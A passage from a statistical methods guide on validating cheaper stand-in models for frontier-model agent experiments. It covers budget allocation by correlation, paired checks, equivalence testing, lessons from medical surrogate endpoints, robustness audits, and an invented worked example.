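The success rates correlate perfectly without the treatment and at 0.94 with it, but the gains have zero correlation. A researcher who put 0.94 into the formula would expect to save more than half the budget but would lose money.

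Chance also lowers r. If the outcome is success or failure and each task gets one run with the treatment and one without, the measured gain can only be −100, 0 or +100 points. Suppose the true gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance adds 60. Even if the true gains of the two models agree perfectly, the correlation between the measured gains is

r = 20² / (20² + 60²) = 0.10

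This is below every break-even point in the table. Repeating each task nine times in both conditions would raise r to 0.5, but it would also use up expensive target runs that could estimate the average effect more precisely on new tasks. The method therefore suits experiments with a graded outcome, such as the distance covered in a maze, and treatments whose effect differs greatly from task to task. It will seldom be worthwhile for a rare yes-or-no outcome.

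The researcher also has to estimate r from a pilot on both models. Peherstorfer and colleagues find that a small pilot is usually enough because the best division of the budget changes only slowly with r. But their substitutes were very good. In one example, a simplified model of a bending plate ran about 270,000 times faster than the full simulation and correlated with it at 0.998. No one appears to have published such correlations for treatment effects in teams of language-model agents, and they will certainly be lower. With 20 shared tasks and a measured correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.87. Across that range, a stand-in 15 times cheaper could produce anything from a loss to a large saving. With 100 tasks the interval narrows to between 0.58 and 0.79, but the pilot may have used up most of the target budget. Its runs can still count towards the final estimate,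 though choosing α from the same data introduces a small bias.

### The developer's own cheaper model

A researcher can use a cheaper model from the target's developer, such as GPT-6 Luna for GPT-6.2 Astra, instead of an open-weight model. The developer runs both models, which removes some differences in serving software. The two may also share training data and methods, which would make similar behaviour plausible, but developers rarely publish enough to confirm that they do.

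The evidence that such siblings behave alike is mixed. In the simulated clinic of *Worse Together*, putting all of a patient's facts into one call helped teams of GPT-5.6 Sol and its cheaper sibling Terra, but not teams of the open-weight Qwen3.8-max. Terra was therefore the better stand-in for Sol. But Qwen would have been a better stand-in for Claude Opus 5 than Opus's sibling Sonnet 5, because the change helped Sonnet much more than Opus.

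Siblings also differed widely in the paired mazes, the sepsis task and the fishery, where an open-weight model matched GPT-4-turbo better than OpenAI's own GPT-4o-mini did. In Nekrutenko's results, Opus's siblings Sonnet and Haiku matched it no better than qwen3.6:27b did.

The stand-in most similar to the target model is the same model at a lower reasoning effort. In the Vals AI experiment, medium effort cost about a sixth as much as maximum effort for a single Opus agent, and about a thirteenth as much for a team. The weights are the same, but the benefit of using a team may differ between settings, as Sol's gains at the two settings suggest.

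A stand-in that matches the frontier model more closely can still be the worse choice if it costs more. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra per token, so its break-even correlation is 0.8, and a correlation of 0.9 would give a relative variance of 0.78. A model 80 times cheaper than Astra would have a lower relative variance, 0.63, with a correlation of only 0.7. That model could be Luna or a small open-weight model. Luna needs no installation, but it lacks the other advantages of open weights. New customers can't fine-tune it because OpenAI has closed that service to them.

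## How can an experimenter check a stand-in before relying on it?

A cheap stand-in saves nothing if its results are wrong for the target model. Size, benchmark scores, a shared developer and answers to single prompts can all help to rule a model out, but none of them can establish that its results transfer. That takes a paired check, which runs part of the experiment on both models. A workable order is:

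1. Write down the claim about the target and the respect in which the finding has to transfer.
2. Test whether a single agent understands the rules and can perform every action.
3. Run a small version of the experiment on several model families and sizes.
4. Choose the conditions for the paired check before seeing any results from the target.
5. Run them on both models and compare the treatment effects.
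6. Decide by a rule written down in advance.
7. Report the models, versions and settings.

### The claim decides the test

"Messages help teams of agents" is too vague to check. A checkable version names the target, the task, the team and the scale: on these repair tasks, a message channel raises the success rate of four-agent teams running on GPT-6.2 Astra by as many percentage points as it does with the stand-in, give or take 10. Each of the five respects calls for a different comparison:

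| Respect | What the paired check has to show |
|---|---|
| Level | The success rates are close in every condition |
| Ranking | The conditions come in the same order, apart from near ties |
| Direction | The effect is clearly above zero in both models, or clearly below zero in both |
| Size | The two effects differ by less than a stated margin |
| Mechanism | Removing the suspected cause makes the effect disappear in both models |

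A researcher who only wants to pick the best of five team structures needs the ranking to transfer, but doesn't need to test whether effect sizes do. A ranking can transfer even when success rates differ. For example, the equation that Kim and colleagues fitted was better at predicting which structure would do best than at predicting success rates.

### Rules and actions, one agent at a time

A short quiz shows whether a model has understood the rules. Malenfant quizzed five models on the hazard game's payoffs, and they answered correctly 99.7% to 100% of the time, so misreading the payoffs can't explain why they behaved so differently. But a good score doesn't predict how a model will behave, as Claude Fable 5's readiness to accept a loss shows.

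The researcher should also ask one agent to perform each action, such as messaging a named teammate, reading the reply and submitting a file. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that 18% of a small model's actions were prose where the harness required a tool call. For example, the model wrote that it had cancelled a meeting but had not called the tool that cancels meetings. In a team, the other agents would treat the meeting as cancelled.

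An experimenter needs more than ten successful attempts before relying on a stand-in. Sixty in a row rule out a failure rate above 5%, and 300 in a row rule out a rate above 1%, both with 95% confidence. If the stand-in fails, the experimenter should check the serving software first. The same tests should also be run on the frontier model, because a defect in the harness may affect only one of the two models.

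### Several families, and the temptation to extrapolate

The next step is a small run on at least two model families, with two sizes from each. If a treatment helps in one family and hurts in another, the direction of its effect depends on the model, and no single stand-in can be trusted to predict the target. Agreement between families is less conclusive than disagreement, because a frontier model may differ from all the models tested. Agreement between two sizes from one family is weaker evidence than agreement between two families, because the two sizes share much of their training.

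Extending a trend from several model sizes to the target is unreliable, because curves that fit the same results can give opposite predictions. Suppose a treatment adds 24 points at 4 billion parameters, 18 at 8 billion and 12 at 16 billion. A straight line falls by 6 points per doubling and predicts a loss of 6 points at 128 billion. A curve that shrinks by the same proportion at each doubling gives 24, 17 and 12, which no affordable experiment could distinguish from the measurements, and predicts a gain of about 4 points at 128 billion.

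Real trends can be less regular. When Karmakar and Chatterjee switched off written reasoning in Qwen3 models, the pass rate for two calls in sequence fell by 9 points at 8 billion parameters and by 12 at 14 billion. A straight line through those two results, again per doubling of model size, predicts a fall of about 16 points at 32 billion, but the pass rate rose by 12 points.

*Feedback That Backfires* takes a more careful approach. It studies why small agents repeat a call that has just failed, and finds that the effect shrinks steadily as model size increases in every family tested. The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters. The paper does not estimate the size at which the effect would vanish, because that size is outside the measured range.

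*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in research on training, where laboratories test a change on small models before applying it to a large one. It concludes that establishing whether a result holds at scale requires experiments on larger models. Predictions from small models succeed most often for pretraining loss (the model's average error in predicting text), which changes smoothly with size. One group predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. Predictions often fail when the training recipe changes along with model size, and an ability that appears only above a certain size can't be studied in smaller models.

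These small models at least follow a scaled-down version of the large model's training recipe. A stand-in from another developer differs from the target in both size and recipe. Developers of closed models also rarely publish a parameter count, so the researcher usually doesn't know how far to extrapolate the trend.

The small model's training settings also affect how well its results transfer. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation* (2025) tested how well small models rank sets of training data for large ones. It reports a rank correlation below 0.75 with standard learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) and above 0.92 with much lower ones. The researchers had to train the large models too in order to discover this.

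A trend is worth using if it goes in the same direction in several model families and correctly predicts the effect in the largest open-weight model available. The researcher writes the prediction down before running that model. If the prediction is wrong, the trend shouldn't be trusted for frontier models. A trend that passes this test is a good reason to choose a particular stand-in, but the paired check is still necessary.

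### What medicine learned about substitutes

Researchers who test cancer drugs have a similar problem. In one kind of early breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about 6 for 20% to die or have a recurrence. If researchers could measure recurrence instead of death, they could finish a trial in about half the time. An outcome that stands in for another like this is called a surrogate endpoint.

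In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate outcome can legitimately replace the true one in a trial. According to *Informed decision‐making*, the surrogate must predict the true outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help us predict the true outcome any better. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

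Medical statisticians now distinguish two kinds of evidence. Association across patients means that patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the true outcome. Association across trials means that treatments with a large effect on the surrogate also have a large effect on the true outcome. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, compare two surrogates for breast cancer:

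| Surrogate | True outcome | Trials (patients) | Across patients | Across trials, R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour found after drug treatment | Survival without relapse or similar events | 12 (11,955) | Hazard ratio 0.44 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Survival without recurrence | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | Correlation 0.90 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

Patients whose tumour disappeared had less than half the risk of a later event. But how well a drug made tumours disappear explained only 3% of the variation in how well it prevented those events.

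One reason is that a third factor can drive both outcomes. A patient with a mild cancer is likely to do well on both, whichever drug she gets. In a stand-in experiment, tasks correspond to patients, treatments to trials, and an easy task to a mild cancer. Another reason is that a treatment can affect the true outcome without acting through the surrogate. A shared notebook might help a target that writes plans in it and do nothing for a stand-in that only copies down what it sees.

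In the worst case, a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the true outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Doctors prescribed it until trials showed that it increased cardiac deaths.

A surrogate can also stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease got worse was an almost perfect surrogate for survival in 10 early trials (R² of 0.98). It was much weaker in a later analysis of 22 trials (0.46), possibly because patients by then had better drugs available once the disease progressed. Similarly, a stand-in that worked for last year's frontier model may fail for this year's.

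Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, applies these ideas to companies that test changes to a language-model product offline before trying them on users. He proves that neither kind of association implies the other. He also shows that noise can make a real relationship look weaker than it is. In his example, the true R² between offline and live effects is 0.6, but the R² between the measured effects is only 0.24. In a real archive of 183 past changes, the relationship was so weak that every change needed a live test under his decision rule.

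### Which conditions to run on both models

Checking one treatment yields one pair of effects, which is evidence only about that treatment and perhaps close variants of it. A researcher who plans to test coordinators, notebooks and voting rules on the stand-in alone should include examples of each in the paired check.

The check should also include at least one condition that had no effect on the stand-in, because it might work on the target. The largest of ten measured effects is usually partly luck, so it will usually look smaller on the target even if the two models are identical. Rerunning the chosen conditions on the stand-in and using only the new results for the comparison removes this bias.

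### Comparing two treatment effects

The central quantity is the difference between the effects:

D = (target with treatment − target without) − (stand-in with treatment − stand-in without)

In the first section's invented example, D is 2 − 10 = −8 points.

*Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* recommends testing the difference between the effects directly, which here means testing D. A common shortcut is to test each model separately and note that the effect is significant in one and not in the other, but this is a poor guide. *p value variability and subgroup testing* considers two groups with the same true effect, each with a 50% chance of reaching significance. There is a 50% chance that only one of them does.

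D is noisy because it contains the random error of all four success rates. Its standard error is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n + p₃(1 − p₃)/n + p₄(1 − p₄)/n)

where p₁ to p₄ are the success rates in the four cells (two models, each with and without the treatment) and n is the number of runs per cell. Near 50%, each numerator is about 0.25, so SE is about 1/√n.

Detecting a difference between two effects takes roughly four times as many runs in total as detecting a single effect of the same size, a rule of thumb that *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain* also cites. The comparison has four groups of runs instead of two, and each group must be twice as large. In the first section's example, detecting the difference between 20% and 30% needed 290 runs per condition, or 580 in total. Detecting a 10-point difference between two such effects takes about 2,300 runs.

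Few researchers can afford that, so D will often fail to reach significance, and they may conclude that the models respond alike. Suppose the treatment adds 12 points on the stand-in and 2 on the target, with 100 runs per cell. D is −10 with a standard error of 10, so the p-value is 0.32, but the 90% interval runs from −26 to +6. The models might respond alike, or the stand-in might exaggerate the effect by as much as 26 points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", almost always on the basis of a non-significant result.

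### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The data then have to rule this out. With a margin of 10 points, there are two tests, each with a 5% risk of error:

- Is D clearly above −10?
- Is D clearly below +10?

Only if the answer to both is yes may the researcher call the effects equivalent within 10 points. In practice, this means checking whether the whole 90% interval for D lies between −10 and +10. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.)

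The table gives the consequences for success rates near 50% and a margin of 10 points:

| Runs per cell | 90% interval for D | Chance of passing if the true difference is 0 | Chance of passing if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±16.5 points | 0% | 0% |
| 270 | ±10.0 points | about 0% | about 0% |
| 500 | ±7.4 points | 45% | 26% |
| 860 | ±5.6 points | 80% | 43% |
| 2,470 | ±3.3 points | over 99% | 80% |

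At about 270 runs per cell, the interval is just narrow enough to fit, but only if the measured difference is almost exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of passing when the effects really are equal, the researcher needs about 860, or 3,440 runs in total. (This agrees with a table in Lakens, which gives 429 per group for two groups. Four cells double that.)

Half of those runs are on the target. A researcher who only wants to know whether one treatment adds 10 points on the target can test that directly with about 390 target runs per condition, less than half as many as the check requires. A check this precise therefore makes sense only if the stand-in will later replace the target in many other conditions.

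Extra runs on the stand-in can reduce the number of target runs needed. With ten times as many stand-in runs as target runs, that number falls from 860 to about 470 per condition. Giving all four cells the same tasks also helps, because differences in task difficulty then partly cancel. If outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.5 between any two cells, the original 860 falls to about 430.

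Some claims need only one of the two tests. If the only concern is that the stand-in might exaggerate a benefit, the experimenter just needs to show that D is above −10, which takes about 620 runs per cell.

The researcher should base the margin on the decision that depends on the result, and write it down before seeing the target's results. Otherwise the researcher could easily choose a margin that the data happen to satisfy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found that none had a margin stated in advance.

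### A real comparison that stayed undecided

AgentFloor compared gemma4:26b with GPT-5 using a test with a 10-point margin. The models passed over all 270 pairs of runs, but the test was inconclusive for each of the three middle tiers because 45 pairs per tier were too few.

For two calls in sequence, the difference was not significant, but the 95% interval ran from −24 to +7 points, so Gemma could be much worse. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore do not claim equivalence for these tiers. Judging from the interval widths, the experiment would have needed about 240 to 320 pairs per tier to have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test, even if the models were equal.

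Repeating the same tasks more often wouldn't fully solve this. Each tier has five tasks, and the 45 pairs are different wordings and repetitions of them. More repetitions would make the comparison on those five tasks more precise, but wouldn't show how the models compare on other tasks.

These comparisons are also of levels, not treatment effects. Comparing a treatment's effects across the same tiers would have taken about twice as many pairs per condition, assuming equal noise in each.

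### How much else to vary

A paired check can pass with one prompt and fail with another, because rewording a persona may shift one model by 76 points and another by 1. Ye and colleagues designed TRAILS, the checklist mentioned in the section on cooperation, to help researchers decide how many prompt variations to test.

TRAILS sorts the variations into two groups. Design changes alter one of eight aspects of the experiment itself, including the model, the agents' memory, who interacts with whom, and the size of the population. Representation changes keep the experiment the same but alter how the prompt describes it to the agents, for example the format of a persona, the order of instructions, or the way past rounds are summarised.

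The strength of the audit depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the audit should cover |
|---|---|
| Exploratory: this pattern is worth studying | At least another prompt, another random seed and another model |
| Mechanism: this is why the pattern arises | Also the agents' descriptions, their memory, the interaction rules, the environment and the way of measuring |
| Policy: this intervention would work | The most demanding audit, because readers may take the result for a forecast |

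Open-ended simulations and high-stakes subjects, such as public health, need more testing than a simple game does. Nobody can test everything, so Ye and colleagues advise starting with the choices closest to the proposed mechanism, testing several alternatives for each, and using several model families before making any claim about language-model agents in general.

The researcher records the audit on a card with five parts: the claim, the variations and whether each is relevant to the claim, the criteria for success (written before the results are known), the measured sensitivity, and a verdict of robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

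How to interpret a change in the result depends on whether the factor being varied is relevant to the claim. In their simulated social network, Ye and colleagues varied how much like-minded agents were connected to one another at the start. At the lowest level, 46% of interactions were between like-minded agents, compared with 54% at the two higher levels. A claim that echo chambers form is scope-limited because it holds only for some networks. When cooperation changed with the layout of a persona, the verdict was implementation-sensitive because layout is irrelevant to cooperation.

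TRAILS doesn't specify how small a change must be to count as no change, and Ye and colleagues note that null results do not establish robustness. The margin sets that threshold, and the two one-sided tests check whether the change falls within it. A sensible minimum for a stand-in is to run the paired check with two wordings and divide the runs between them.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the check:

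- the exact version of both models and the dates of the runs
- the precision of the weights, the serving software or host, the context length, the sampling settings and the reasoning effort
- the prompts and the harness code
- the number of runs started and the number usable in each cell
- the margin, the decision rule and the date on which the researcher fixed them
- the outcome of every run

The last item matters because two models with equal averages can still disagree on individual cases. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Individual outcomes also let other researchers test a different margin.

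### One invented study, from claim to decision

All the names and numbers in this example are invented. A researcher studies teams of four agents that repair software. She wants to find the best design for a shared board where agents note which file they are editing. Her target is the 1 December 2026 version of a frontier model called Tern 4. A run on Tern costs $3.60, so comparing twelve board designs at 860 runs each would cost about $37,000. She considers three local models as stand-ins: Pine 27B and Pine 9B from one developer, and Reed 31B from another.

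The experimenter claims that the basic board raises the success rate on Tern 4 by the same amount as on the stand-in, to within 10 percentage points. She chooses this margin because she expects a gain of about 20 points, and a board is worth its extra tokens if it adds at least 10. An error of up to 10 points would therefore not change the decision to use one.

**Rules and actions.** All three models answer at least 58 of 60 questions about the rules correctly. Pine 27B and Reed 31B each mark and release files correctly in 300 of 300 attempts. Pine 9B fails to release the file in 19 of 60 attempts. The raw output contains no tool calls that the software missed, so the software didn't cause these failures. The experimenter drops Pine 9B because its teammates would wait for files that nobody was editing.

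**Families and sizes.** In a pilot with 100 runs per condition, the board adds 20 points on Pine 27B and 13 on Reed 31B. The effect has the same direction on both models, and the difference in size could easily be due to chance. The experimenter had decided beforehand to use the model with the most usable runs, which is Pine 27B. Only one size is left in each family, so she can't extrapolate a trend across sizes.

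**Conditions.** The experimenter draws 860 bugs at random and gives each one to each model twice, once with the board and once without it. The prompt explains the board in a paragraph for half of the bugs and in a list for the other half.

If the 90% interval for D lies within ±10 points, she will use Pine. If it lies entirely outside that range, she will reject Pine. Otherwise, she will run the three most promising designs on Tern and drop the rest. She will not keep adding runs until the interval fits, because that would raise the risk of a false pass above 5%.

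**The result.** The runs on Tern cost about $6,200.

| | Without board | With board | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern 4 | 499 of 860 (58.0%) | 628 of 860 (73.0%) | 15.0 points |
| Pine 27B | 388 of 860 (45.1%) | 551 of 860 (64.1%) | 19.0 points |

D is −4.0 points, with a 90% interval from −9.3 to +1.4. She treats the four cells as independent, which is cautious if hard bugs are hard for both models. The interval lies within the margin, so Pine passes. The two models' success rates differ by 9 to 13 points, so the level doesn't transfer, but she never claimed it would.

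Split by wording, D is −2 points with the paragraph and −6 points with the list. The interval for the list runs from −13.6 to +1.6, so the check is inconclusive for the list on its own. She uses the paragraph in all later runs and reports both results.

She runs the twelve designs on Pine. At the low end of the interval, Tern's gain is 9 points smaller than Pine's, so a design that adds 12 points on Pine might add only 3 on Tern. She therefore accepts a design without further tests only if it adds at least 20 points on Pine. She also picks two of the twelve at random and runs them on Tern, for another $6,200. Schultzberg recommends random audits of this kind, because a researcher who stops measuring the target can't notice when the stand-in stops predicting it. The total cost is about a third of that of running everything on Tern. The experimenter would need a new check for teams of twenty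 agents or for a coordinator.

In March the developer replaces Tern 4 with Tern 5. The old results remain valid for Tern 4. To extend them to Tern 5, the experimenter first repeats the tests of rules and actions, then runs the new model on 100 bugs without the board for $360. If the success rate is still near 58%, she can keep the bugs, the margin and all of Pine's runs, provided that Pine's weights, software and settings haven't changed. She still has to run both conditions on Tern 5, because the board's effect may differ even if the success rate without it is the same.

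If Tern 5 solves 88% of the bugs without the board, the board can add at most 12 points, so Pine's 19-point gain can't transfer on these tasks. She then needs harder bugs, and she has to repeat Pine's half of the check on them because Pine has never worked on them.
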